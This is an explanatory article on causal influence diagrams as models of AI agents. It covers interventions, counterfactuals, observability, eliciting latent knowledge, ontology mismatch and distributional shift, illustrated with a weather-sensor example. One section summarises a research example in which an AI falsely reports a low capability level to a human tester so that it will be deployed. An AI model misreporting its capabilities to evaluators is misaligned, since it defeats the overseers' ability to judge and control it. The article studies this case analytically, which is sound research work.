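# Causal influence diagrams as models of agents, training environments and distributional shift

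## What is a causal influence diagram?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of cause and effect for a situation in which an agent makes a choice. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows run from causes to their effects. The agent sets the decision variables, utility variables score the outcome from the agent's point of view, and chance variables describe the environment. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to specify what an AI system can observe and what its training rewards, and then to work out how a system that earns high reward would behave. CIDs combine influence diagrams, which decision analysts devised in the 1970s, with the causal graphs of computer scientist Judea Pearl.

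Suppose an AI system reads a sensor and reports whether the sun is shining. This is a simplified version of an example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), with one sensor and round numbers. The variables Y, M and D represent the weather, the sensor reading and the agent's answer, with 1 meaning sun and 0 meaning no sun. The probability of sun is 0.6, and M matches Y 90% of the time, whether or not the sun is out. The agent sees M and chooses D, and its utility U is 1 if D = Y and 0 otherwise. In the original example, the agent receives three measurements and a question, and its score cannot depend directly on Y because the developers do not see the sun either. The simplified version ignores that difficulty and scores the answer against the actual weather.

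### Graphs and the probabilities on them

The diagram for the weather reporter has four arrows. Y → M is there because the weather affects the sensor reading, and M → D because the agent sees that reading. Y → U and D → U are there because the score is based on comparing the agent's answer with the weather. A diagram like this is called a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that every edge has a direction, and "acyclic" means that following the arrows out of a node never leads back to it, so no variable is its own cause. The parents of a node are the nodes with an arrow straight into it, and its descendants are all the nodes reachable from it along the arrows. In this diagram, the parents of U are Y and D, the descendants of M are D and U, and Y has no parents.

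We first consider only Y → M, without the agent. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph together with a joint probability distribution that fits it. The distribution fits the graph if the probability of any full set of values equals the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given the values of its parents.

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of the i-th variable. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The factorisation can require far fewer numbers than a full probability table. For twenty yes-or-no variables, the full table needs 1,048,575 numbers, while the factorisation needs at most 80 if no variable has more than two parents.

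Three probabilities determine the joint distribution of the weather and the sensor: P(Y=1) = 0.6, P(M=1 | Y=1) = 0.9 and P(M=1 | Y=0) = 0.1. Multiplying P(Y) by P(M | Y) gives this distribution.

| | M = 1 (reads sun) | M = 0 (reads no sun) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 (sun) | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Y = 0 (no sun) | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 |

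If the sensor reads "sun", we can discard the right-hand column. Sunshine accounts for 0.54 of the remaining 0.58, so P(Y=1 | M=1) = 0.54/0.58 = 0.931. After a reading of "no sun", the probability that the sun is not shining is 0.36/0.42 = 0.857. The sensor is equally reliable in both kinds of weather, but sunshine was more likely to begin with, so a reading of "sun" is more likely to be correct.

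### What makes a graph causal

Nothing so far makes the arrow from Y to M causal, because the network M → Y fits the same table equally well. With P(M=1) = 0.58, P(Y=1 | M=1) = 0.931 and P(Y=1 | M=0) = 0.143, it gives the same four joint probabilities, up to rounding. The two graphs' predictions differ only when somebody interferes with the system.

An intervention changes the mechanism that sets a variable and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. The simplest kind, which Pearl writes do(X = x), forces X to take the value x whatever its parents are doing. To find its effect, delete the factor for X from the product and put X = x into the factors that remain:

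P(v | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X

This holds for sets of values in which X = x, and all other sets have probability zero. The rule is called the truncated factorisation. A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network in which this rule gives the correct probabilities under every intervention on one or more variables.

Holding a bright lamp to the sensor so that it reads "sun" in any weather is the intervention do(M=1). It deletes the factor P(m | y) and leaves only P(y), so the probability of sunshine, P(Y=1 | do(M=1)), stays at 0.6. Observing a "sun" reading without intervening would raise it to 0.931. The reversed graph M → Y would wrongly give 0.931 in both cases, because it treats the reading as a cause of the weather. Intervening on Y, however, gives the same result as observing it. P(M=1 | do(Y=1)) equals the conditional probability, 0.9, because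 Y has no parents from which the intervention could cut it off. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a similar example in which seeing healthy grass makes it 90% likely that the sprinkler is on, but transplanting healthy grass into the garden leaves the probability at 50%.

The rule assumes that an intervention on X affects nothing else directly, which is not always true. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, give the example of handing someone a large sum of stolen money and telling them that it is stolen. This counts as an intervention on how wealthy they feel if they have no scruples, but for most people the theft would also affect their happiness directly. Recognising a clean intervention therefore requires already knowing some causal facts. For this reason, Heckerman and Shachter defined cause in terms of decisions,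 so that a decision causes a variable if the variable could come out differently under different choices. The drawback of this definition is that causal claims among chance variables hold only relative to a stated set of decisions.

There are other ways to give such graphs causal meaning, and *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) surveys them. The version Dawid finds cleanest adds non-random nodes that indicate interventions. In the weather reporter example, all of these versions lead to the same calculations.

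An intervention can replace a variable's conditional distribution instead of setting the variable to a constant. For example, swapping the sensor for a less reliable one changes P(m | y). CIDs represent a change of environment with soft interventions like this one.

### Adding an agent

Friedl and colleagues define a CID as a Bayesian network whose variables are divided into chance, decision and utility variables. It specifies conditional probabilities for the chance and utility variables, and the agent has to supply those for the decisions. By convention, circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities, which take real numbers as values.

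An arrow into a decision is an information edge, which means the agent knows the value of that parent when it decides. In the weather reporter, the only information edge is M → D, so the agent must choose its answer based on the reading alone.

Definitions vary slightly. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) forbids arrows out of utility nodes. The earlier *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) allows them, because a ban makes some multi-step problems awkward to draw. The 2019 paper also distinguishes the CID graph, which has only nodes and arrows, from the CID model, which adds the possible values and probabilities. This distinction is useful because much about an agent's incentives follows from the graph alone.

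A policy, written π, is the missing piece: a rule that gives the probability of each decision for every value of what the agent observes. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network with a full joint distribution, and one can compute the expected utility. For the weather reporter:

E[U] = the sum, over all values of y, m and d, of P(y) × P(m | y) × π(d | m) × U(y, d)

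Since U is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the probability that the agent answers correctly. An agent that does not randomise has four possible policies.

| Policy | Correct when | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sensor (D = M) | M = Y | 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9 |
| Always answer "sun" | Y = 1 | 0.6 |
| Always answer "no sun" | Y = 0 | 0.4 |
| Contradict the sensor | M ≠ Y | 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1 |

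An optimal policy maximises expected utility. Here it is D = M, which has an expected utility of 0.9. The posteriors give the same result. After a reading of "sun", the answer "sun" is right with probability 0.931, and after a reading of "no sun", the answer "no sun" is right with probability 0.857. The agent should therefore repeat the sensor's reading in both cases. Weighting the two success rates by how often each reading occurs gives 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.857 = 0.9.

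Randomising cannot raise the agent's expected utility above that of the best deterministic policy. Any randomised policy for a single decision is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its expected utility is the corresponding average of theirs. For example, an agent that matched its answers to its beliefs would say "sun" 93.1% of the time after a reading of "sun" and "no sun" 85.7% of the time after a reading of "no sun". It would be right with probability 0.823.

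### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

Even a causal Bayesian network cannot answer some questions about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose the sun was shining and the sensor read "sun". What would the sensor have read at that moment if the sun had not been shining? The network gives the probability of each reading on sunless days in general, but the answer here also depends on the sensor's condition on this occasion, and the actual reading is evidence about that condition.

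A structural causal model handles such counterfactual questions by moving all the randomness into separate noise variables. Each variable in the graph is then a deterministic function of its parents and its own noise, and in the version Everitt and colleagues use, the noise variables are independent of one another. Suppose the sensor's noise variable E equals 1 with probability 0.1. If E = 0, the sensor reports the weather correctly, and if E = 1, it reports the opposite. Since there was sun and the sensor read "sun", we can infer that E = 0. We then set Y to 0, keep E = 0, and recompute M, which shows that the sensor would certainly have read "no sun".

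The same probabilities also fit a model in which the sensor works perfectly with probability 0.8, is stuck at "sun" with probability 0.1 and is stuck at "no sun" with probability 0.1. It still reads "sun" on 90% of sunny occasions and on 10% of the others, and every do-intervention on Y or M has the same effect as before. But the counterfactual is different. Given sun and a reading of "sun", the sensor was working with probability 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 and stuck at "sun" with probability 0.111. So there is an 11.1% chance that it would have read "sun" even if there had been no sun.

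Carey builds a pair of this kind for the sprinkler and the lawn, and reports the objection that answers to questions comparing two incompatible worlds rest on assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. An engineer could open the casing and find out whether this sensor sticks or misfires at random, but that would mean observing the noise and so adding a variable to the model. No amount of data on Y and M alone would show which of the two it does.

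A structural causal influence model is a structural causal model with an agent in it. Its chance and utility variables have functions, but a decision variable has none until the agent selects a policy. Everitt and colleagues need this extra structure because some of their definitions of an incentive depend on how a decision or a utility would have differed if some variable had been different. A plain CID is enough for expected utilities and interventions.

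### Where the diagrams came from

Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers. Shachter's *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (1985) credits Miller, Merkhofer and Howard with developing them in 1976 as a computer-aided modelling tool, and Howard and Matheson with extending them in 1981. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams*, which the journal *Decision Analysis* reprinted in 2005, presented the diagram as a description that a computer could process and people without technical training could read.

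The alternative at the time was the decision tree, which gives every possible course of events its own branch. A tree for the weather reporter has eight end points, and each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) says the diagram replaced awkward manipulations of such trees. Shachter published an algorithm for solving decision problems on the diagram itself in 1984. Pearl's note *Influence diagrams* (2005), however, says the original diagrams had only a mild influence because they lacked a formal basis for tasks such as reading independences off the graph and computing efficiently.

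In these early diagrams, an arrow between two chance variables stood for probabilistic dependence. An analyst could have drawn M → Y for the weather reporter without changing the joint distribution or the best policy. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, used a bet on a fair coin to show how this could mislead. If the diagram leaves out the coin, it needs no arrow from the bet to winning, because the chance of winning is one half whichever side the gambler picks. Yet on any given toss, changing the bet changes whether the gambler wins. They called an influence diagram causal if, once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, the variable stays the same whatever the decision-maker chooses.

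That condition restricts only the effects of decisions. The diagram with M → Y still satisfies it, because the agent's answer affects neither the weather nor the sensor. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues required every arrow to be causal, which rules out M → Y, and noted that the older literature had often required only the weaker condition. The stronger requirement makes no difference for an agent that faces a single choice in a fixed environment, but it matters a lot once somebody tampers with the sensor.

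In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed functional influence diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues later renamed structural causal influence models. In 2003 Koller and Milch published multi-agent influence diagrams, which represent games by giving each agent its own decisions and utilities.

Decision analysts had used influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues (2019) instead use them to predict what a machine learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective. Their running example is a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system cannot measure the user's physical activity, so it relies on a step count. The graph has the same structure as the weather reporter's, with activity in place of sunshine and the step count in place of the sensor.

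### Agents that act more than once

Much of AI research studies agents that act repeatedly, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent sees the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. A simple drawing of this process has a loop from state to action and back to state, which an acyclic graph cannot contain.

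A CID can represent a process that unfolds over time by including a separate copy of each variable for every step. The state S₁ has an information edge to the action A₁, S₁ and A₁ both have arrows to S₂, and the pattern repeats at each later step. Each action is a decision node and each reward a utility node, and the agent maximises the expected sum of the rewards. If the agent observes only an imperfect signal of the state, the information edge starts from the signal instead. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses CIDs in this way for partially observed processes, and splits each state into several variables with causal arrows both within a time step and from one step to the next.

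The alternative is to treat the whole policy as one decision. A single node Π has one value for each policy the agent could adopt, and the individual actions become chance variables whose parents are Π and whatever the agent sees at that step. Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram with a single decision is therefore adequate for choosing a policy in a Markov decision process. In the weather reporter diagram, Π would have four values, one for each row of the table of policies, and D would become a chance variable with parents Π and M. The expected utilities would not change. In general, the number of values of Π can grow quickly. With two states, two actions and three steps, there are four deterministic policies if the agent must use the same rule throughout, and 64 if the rule may differ from step to step.

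Redrawing also has a less obvious drawback. Π has no parents, because the agent chooses its policy before observing anything, so the arrows into the decision no longer show what the agent knows when it acts. Π also affects the score through D, whereas the decision in the original diagram affected the score directly. Some of the main theorems about CIDs cover only decisions that affect the score directly.

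## How does a diagram show what an agent can and cannot observe?

Friedl and colleagues use the information edges in a diagram to classify its variables as observable or latent. At a decision D, the parents of D are observable and every other variable is latent. In the weather reporter, the sensor reading M is observable and the weather Y is latent. The score U is latent too, because the agent gets it only after answering.

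An agent can still know a good deal about a latent variable. The weather reporter never sees Y, but the arrow Y → M means that the reading M provides evidence about Y.

Whether a variable is observable or latent depends on the agent and the decision. Suppose somebody asks the weather reporter the same question again, at a second decision D₂, and the agent has no record of the first round. M has no arrow into D₂, so it is latent there, although it was observable at D. The agent's best answer is "sun", which is right 60% of the time. If the agent can see its own first answer, the diagram has an arrow D → D₂. M is still latent at D₂, but the agent can infer it because the first answer repeated the reading, and the success rate returns to 90%.

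An agent has perfect recall if the parents of each decision include all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that lack it. In one game, Bob submits a move in advance and has to confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. The diagram shows this by having no arrow from his first decision to his second.

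Statisticians use "latent" differently, for a variable that is missing from their data and that they must infer from what they measured. If a weather station's archive includes hours of sunshine, Y is not latent for a statistician who studies the archive, but it is latent for an agent that sees only M. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that in ordinary causal diagrams, a double-headed arrow between two variables marks unobserved causes that they share, without showing how many there are or what they are. A CID can instead give a latent variable its own node, and it needs to do so if the score or a question refers to that variable.

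### The agent, the developers and the environment

The chance variables in a diagram represent the environment, and the arrows into D show what the agent sees. These are easy to confuse with each other and with what the developers see. Friedl and colleagues point out that diagrams usually leave developers implicit, although they too observe some variables and not others. A diagram can include them by adding a node for their judgement of the answer, with arrows into it from whatever they can see. In the weather reporter example, a variable may be visible to the agent, the developers, both or neither.

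| | Developers observe it | Latent for the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent observes it | M, if the developers receive the readings too | M, if only the agent receives them |
| Latent for the agent | Y, if the developers look out of the window | Y, if nobody looks |

The developers' column matters in training because their feedback cannot depend directly on something they do not observe. It also matters for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train an AI system to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* without specifying whose latents they meant. Friedl and colleagues take them to be the variables that the questioner does not observe, which the AI may observe directly or have to infer.

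Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, so it was once latent for nearly everyone. By 1846, astronomers had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. That September, Johann Gottfried Galle used a telescope in Berlin to find the planet within about one degree of the calculated position. Friedl and colleagues represent his use of the telescope as an extra parent of his decision node, which makes Neptune observable for Galle but leaves it latent for astronomers who had not yet seen it.

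Strictly speaking, Galle saw an image of Neptune in an eyepiece. A more detailed diagram would have an arrow from Neptune to the image and another from the image to Galle's decision. Neptune would then be latent again, though the image would be a very good measurement of it. The modeller has to choose whether to treat the planet or the image as observed, and the choice makes little difference as long as the image is reliable.

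Observing something is also different from understanding it. Galileo saw Neptune through his telescope in 1612 and 1613 but took it for a star. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drone that carries a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The drone streams both feeds to a human, so the human and the AI have the same observables, and the real shapes of nearby objects are latent for both. But the human cannot interpret the LiDAR points, so the AI may guess the shapes much better.

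The same thing could happen with the weather sensor if it output an unlabelled voltage. Someone who knew which voltage meant sun would be right 90% of the time. Someone who took the voltage for noise would always answer "sun" and be right 60% of the time. The diagram of the environment has an arrow from M into the decision in both cases, so it does not distinguish the two people. We need a diagram of each person's beliefs to do that.

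### Objective and subjective models

Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams: an objective model, which describes the environment accurately, and a subjective model, which represents the agent's beliefs about it. The agent uses its subjective model to work out what its observations imply, but the objective model determines how often the agent is right.

Suppose the weather reporter has the right graph but believes that the sensor is accurate only 70% of the time. After a reading of "no sun", it calculates the probability of sunshine as 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28) = 0.391, so it still answers "no sun". It expects to be right 70% of the time but is right 90% of the time. If it believes that the accuracy is 55%, the probability becomes 0.27/(0.27 + 0.22) = 0.551. It then answers "sun" whatever the reading, and its success rate falls to 60%. The reporter follows the sensor, which is the best policy, whenever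 it believes the accuracy is above 60%. A wrong subjective model can therefore be harmless in a given environment, and nobody could detect the error from the agent's answers in that environment alone.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) includes the subjective model as a variable in the objective model, and this variable can take a different value for each agent. Beliefs then have causes. For instance, the way an agent makes decisions may affect how carefully it thinks about its model.

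A single subjective diagram only approximates a person's causal beliefs. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, describes a test in which Ambuehl and Huang asked people how likely various outcomes would be under different interventions. Causal graphs explained some of the answers but left much of the variation unexplained.

### Too little information or a wrong model

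An agent can be wrong because it observes too little or because its model is wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who must decide whether a player is offside (Y) from the linesmen's report (X). In the first case, the linesmen are 99% accurate and the referee rightly trusts them. He will sometimes make a wrong call, but nobody with his information could do better. In the second case, the linesmen are always right, but the referee thinks they took bribes. His subjective model has no arrow from Y to X, so he ignores an accurate report and disallows a valid goal.

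If 60% of the close calls really are offside, a referee who ignores his linesmen will always rule offside.

| | Referee trusts the linesmen | Referee thinks they are bribed |
|---|---|---|
| Linesmen 99% accurate | right 99% of the time | right 60% of the time |
| Linesmen always right | right 100% of the time | right 60% of the time |

Better linesmen help only the referee who listens to them. More information from the linesmen would not help the suspicious referee, who needs a better model.

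Friedl and colleagues also define when an agent has enough information. An agent is in a position to guess Y correctly if, for every observation it could make, one value of Y is the most likely and has zero probability of being wrong. They prove that this is equivalent to being able to know Y, because if the best guess is never wrong after a given observation, its probability given that observation is 1. The condition is strict enough that neither the referee with 99% accurate linesmen nor the weather reporter meets it. The suspicious referee with perfect linesmen does, because the condition depends only on the objective model.

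An agent with enough information and the right model can still reason badly. Friedl and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every agent uses its model optimally. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the decision-maker passes information along only some of the paths in the true causal graph, and reasoning from effect to cause can be harder than reasoning from cause to effect. The weather reporter has to reason from effect to cause because the weather causes the sensor reading. A person who knows that the sensor is 90% accurate might still fail to take that step, and would then answer "sun" every time, just like someone who thought the sensor was broken.

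### Can an agent be wrong about what it observes?

Friedl and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the subjective model contains the same variables as the objective model and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The second assumption means that the decision has the same parents in both models, and that if the sensor reads "sun", the agent believes that it reads "sun".

This assumption still allows the agent to be wrong about the world. If somebody holds a lamp to the sensor, the agent is right about the reading and wrong only about the weather. Galileo was likewise right about the point of light he saw. The assumption fails if the agent misreads its input, for example because a software fault sometimes flips the reading on its way to the agent. The modeller can fix this by adding a variable for the reading as the agent receives it, and drawing the arrow into D from that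 variable. But the sensor's own reading then becomes latent, so the agent may be wrong about something that the original diagram treated as given.

The two assumptions do not guarantee that the agent always has a definite belief. Suppose the agent is certain that two sensors are perfect, but they disagree. Its subjective model gives this observation probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined. An agent that allows even a small chance of a fault avoids the problem.

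### Ontology mismatch

The assumption that both models have the same variables is harder to defend. Christiano and colleagues call it an ontology mismatch when this assumption fails, where an ontology is the set of things a model represents as existing. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. A human's model has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI's model might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this case, because a simple program can search the points for the diamond and look up which location in the human's model matches.

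Translation can also lose information. The blog post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers an AI that models bacteria and a human who has only the concept of being sick. Translating the AI's knowledge into the human's terms removes the details about the bacteria, so their effects look like chance. The post tentatively concludes that this need not be a fundamental problem, since events that people cannot understand are harmful only if they have consequences that people do understand. That argument still requires the consequences to be translated correctly. ARC, the research organisation that published the 2021 report, describes learning to map between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty in the report.

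In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the most accurate model contains none of the familiar variables. They think an AI is unlikely to simply describe the world in terms of a deeper physics than ours. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise the AI's variables as abstractions. It is unclear what it would then mean for the AI to answer a question about the diamond honestly.

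Wentworth and Lorell (2025) are more optimistic that such mismatches are rare. In *Natural Latents*, they point out that children learn words from a few examples and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise. They also prove when translation must be possible. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about a pair of observations, and each explains the connection between the observations with its own latent variable. The first agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever latent the second uses, if and only if each observation alone determines the first agent's latent.

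Sunshine fails this test if the observations are the readings of two separate sensors, each 90% accurate. It explains why the readings tend to agree, but neither reading shows for certain whether the sun is out. Another agent could use the first reading as its latent variable and predict the pair just as well, and nothing in its model would determine the weather. If two stations each had a thousand independent sensors, the majority at either station would make it almost certain whether the sun was out, and an approximate version of the theorem would apply. This suggests that concepts translate best when they leave evidence in many places. The theorem does not cover the suspicious referee, because he and his linesmen make different predictions.

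### Agents with different models of each other

An agent can also be wrong about what other agents observe or want. Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) normally assume that everybody knows the true diagram, and knows that everybody else knows it. Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, let agents hold conflicting models of each other. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) take this further in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*.

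In one example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capability level truthfully. The level is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The human sees both the true level and the AI's report, then decides whether to deploy the system. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. But the AI wrongly believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities. Its model has no arrow from the true level to the human's decision, which means that the human cannot observe the true level. In this model, the human gets 1 for deploying a low-capability system and −5 for deploying a high-capability one.

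The AI therefore always reports "low" and expects the human to deploy it every time. This makes sense in the AI's model, where even a human who knew the report was always "low" would expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from deploying, which is better than 0. In reality, the human catches the lie whenever the level is high, so the AI's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 1 if it had been honest.

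An incomplete-information diagram represents agents' differing beliefs with a set of models, one of which is the true, or objective, model. Each model consists of a multi-agent diagram and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the models in the set. Two models are enough to represent an AI that wrongly thinks it and a human agree. In the true model, the human is certain of the true model and the AI is certain of the mistaken one. In the mistaken model, both are certain of the mistaken model. Because each model specifies beliefs about the models in the set, it also determines what the AI thinks the human thinks the AI thinks, and so on.

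Game theorists usually assume that agents start from the same prior and that their beliefs differ because they have different information. The human and the AI cannot share a prior here, because the AI gives the true model probability zero in both models. A shared prior would also have to give it probability zero, yet the human is certain that it is true.

Dropping the shared prior makes it harder to predict what the agents will do. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others'. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if the models are finite and the agents have perfect recall, but the behavior it prescribes can be unreasonable. The human assigns zero probability to the AI's mistaken model, so an equilibrium may have the human act at random in that model, even though the AI expects the human to act rationally.

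One proposal is to cut off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth and work upwards from the bottom. Suppose the AI thinks that the human expects an honest report. The human in the AI's model will then deploy the system if and only if it reports "low", so the AI always reports "low". The real human foresees this, checks the report against the true level and deploys the system only if the two match.

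Foxabbott and colleagues hope their diagrams will help with eliciting latent knowledge, where the human and the AI may have different concepts. The models in the set can contain different variables, so the formalism can represent an ontology mismatch. But the definition doesn't specify which variable in one model corresponds to which in another, so translating between them remains a separate problem.

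## How is a change of environment represented, and which changes are not?

An agent that learned in one environment may have to act in another. The weather reporter's sensor could jam, or its owners could move the reporter to a cloudier country. Machine learning researchers call any such change in the environment's probabilities a distributional shift. CIDs represent a shift as an intervention that replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables.

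Friedl and colleagues write σ for a shift. If σ supplies new mechanisms for the variables in a set S, the joint distribution becomes

P(v; σ) = [product over the variables in S of σ(vᵢ | pa*ᵢ)] × [product over all other variables of P(vᵢ | paᵢ)]

The asterisk in pa*ᵢ means that a new mechanism may have different parents from the old one, as long as the new arrows do not create a cycle. In the original version of the weather reporter, temperature measurements are normally distributed, and a move to a hotter country changes their mean from 10°C to 20°C and their standard deviation from 5°C to 4°C. This shift replaces only the factor for temperature. A real move would probably affect rainfall too, and the shift would then have to replace both factors.

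### Hard, soft, local and mixed interventions

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant. For example, do(M = 0) represents the sensor jamming at "no sun". The variable then has no parents (*Towards Realistic Models of Change*, 2026). A soft intervention can replace the variable's conditional distribution with any other, and a hard intervention is the special case that puts all the probability on a single value.

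Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use a narrower class. A local intervention applies a fixed function f to the variable's value and takes no account of any other variable. The new probability of a value is the total old probability of all the values that f turns into it:

P(vᵢ | paᵢ; σ) = the sum of P(v′ᵢ | paᵢ) over every v′ᵢ with f(v′ᵢ) = vᵢ

There are only four such functions for a yes-or-no sensor. One leaves the reading unchanged, one turns every reading into "sun", one turns every reading into "no sun", and one swaps the two. Adding a constant to a numerical variable is also local, as when a thermometer starts to read two degrees too high.

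A mixed intervention carries out one of several interventions at random, and its joint distribution is the average of their joint distributions, weighted by the probability of each intervention. If a fault swaps the reading of the 90% accurate sensor with probability 0.25, the sensor is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. This mixture of two local interventions therefore has the same effect as replacing the sensor with one that is 70% accurate.

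We can state local interventions without knowing the graph. By contrast, a soft intervention that makes the weather depend on the sensor reading, with a new distribution P′(y | m), would create a cycle if the weather already causes the reading, so we need the graph to know whether the intervention is possible. Fixing the sensor at 0 makes sense under any graph. Richens and Everitt needed this property because they wanted to prove that an agent's responses to shifts reveal the causal graph, so their list of shifts could not assume the graph. They also count hiding an input from the agent as a local intervention.

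The restriction rules out some ordinary changes. No mixture of local interventions on M alone can raise the sensor's accuracy from 90% to 95%, because a function of the reading cannot add information about the weather. A mixture that sets the weather and the sensor together can produce the same probabilities as the better sensor, although neither variable then affects the other. It would set both to "sun" 57% of the time, both to "no sun" 38% of the time, the weather to "sun" and the sensor to "no sun" 3% of the time, and the reverse 2% of the time. Richens and Everitt note that such mixtures can produce any joint distribution over the environment.

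### Marking a shift in the graph

A regime node, usually drawn as a square, shows where a shift enters the diagram. It has an arrow into each variable whose mechanism the shift may change. For the weather reporter, a regime node F with the values "normal" and "jammed" would have one arrow, into M. F needs no probability distribution, because we can work out what happens if the sensor jams without deciding how likely that is.

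The missing arrows also represent assumptions. F has no arrow into Y, so we are assuming that the chance of sun is the same whether or not the sensor has jammed. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, explains that assumptions of this kind allow us to reuse data from one regime in another. If we estimated the chance of sun at 0.6 while the sensor worked, we can keep that estimate after it jams.

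A shift can also add or remove a variable's parents. A jammed sensor no longer responds to the weather, but the arrow Y → M stays in the diagram because the sensor does respond in the normal regime. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) states the general convention of drawing every parent that a variable has in at least one regime.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for medical data. In one example, a health service screens more people for lung cancer, so doctors diagnose some patients earlier, before they have lost much weight. The diagram has a single arrow from the screening policy to weight loss.

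### Two shifts for the weather reporter

Suppose first that the sensor jams at 0, so it always reads "no sun", while the chance of sun stays at 0.6. An agent that keeps its old policy of repeating the reading is now right 40% of the time. The best policy is to always answer "sun", which is right 60% of the time, so the agent's regret for keeping the old policy is 0.2.

Suppose instead that the sensor works normally but the chance of sun falls to 0.05. The sensor correctly reads "sun" with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and falsely reads "sun" with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. After a "sun" reading, the probability of sun is 0.045/0.14 = 0.321, so the agent should answer "no sun" even then. Always answering "no sun" is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for repeating the sensor.

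| Policy | Original environment | Sensor jammed at 0 | Chance of sun 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sensor | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Always answer "sun" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Always answer "no sun" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Contradict the sensor | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

In the second case, the old policy scores the same as before, and someone who checked only the agent's success rate would not know that a better policy had become available. Repeating the sensor is the best policy as long as the chance of sun is between 10% and 90%, so many changes of climate would not require a new policy.

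The change of climate is also a mixture of local interventions. Forcing Y to 0 with probability 11/12, and otherwise leaving it alone, reduces the chance of sun from 0.6 to 0.05.

### Why training data may not settle the response

In supervised learning, a system learns from labelled examples to predict a label Y from features X. Richens and Everitt draw this as a CID with arrows Y → X, X → D, Y → U and D → U, where D is the predicted label. This is the weather reporter's diagram with the sensor reading as the feature. A regime node with an arrow into X represents a shift in the features. If the agent knows which shift has occurred, the regime node also has an arrow into D.

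With enough examples, the system can learn the joint distribution of X and Y to any desired accuracy. As with the weather and the sensor, an arrow in either direction fits the data, but the right response to a shift can depend on which direction is true. For example, an agent might know the probability table for weather and readings, and then learn that somebody has fixed M at 0.

| | Probability of sun after do(M = 0) | Best answer |
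|---|---|---|
| Weather causes the reading (Y → M) | 0.6 | "sun" |
| Reading causes the weather (M → Y) | 0.143 | "no sun" |

A system that has only the data does not know, as we do, that sensors do not control the weather. In many real problems, the direction of causation is less obvious. Richens and Everitt call this a hidden causal discovery problem within the task of adapting to a new environment, and note that it cannot be solved from the joint distribution alone without further assumptions.

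Unlabelled data from the new environment can help. If the agent knows that a shift has reduced the chance of sun to 0.05 and sees the share of "sun" readings fall from 58% to 14%, it can conclude that the weather affects the readings. If the readings caused the weather, a change in the mechanism for the weather would have left that share at 58%. The agent must know which variable the shift acted on to reason this way.

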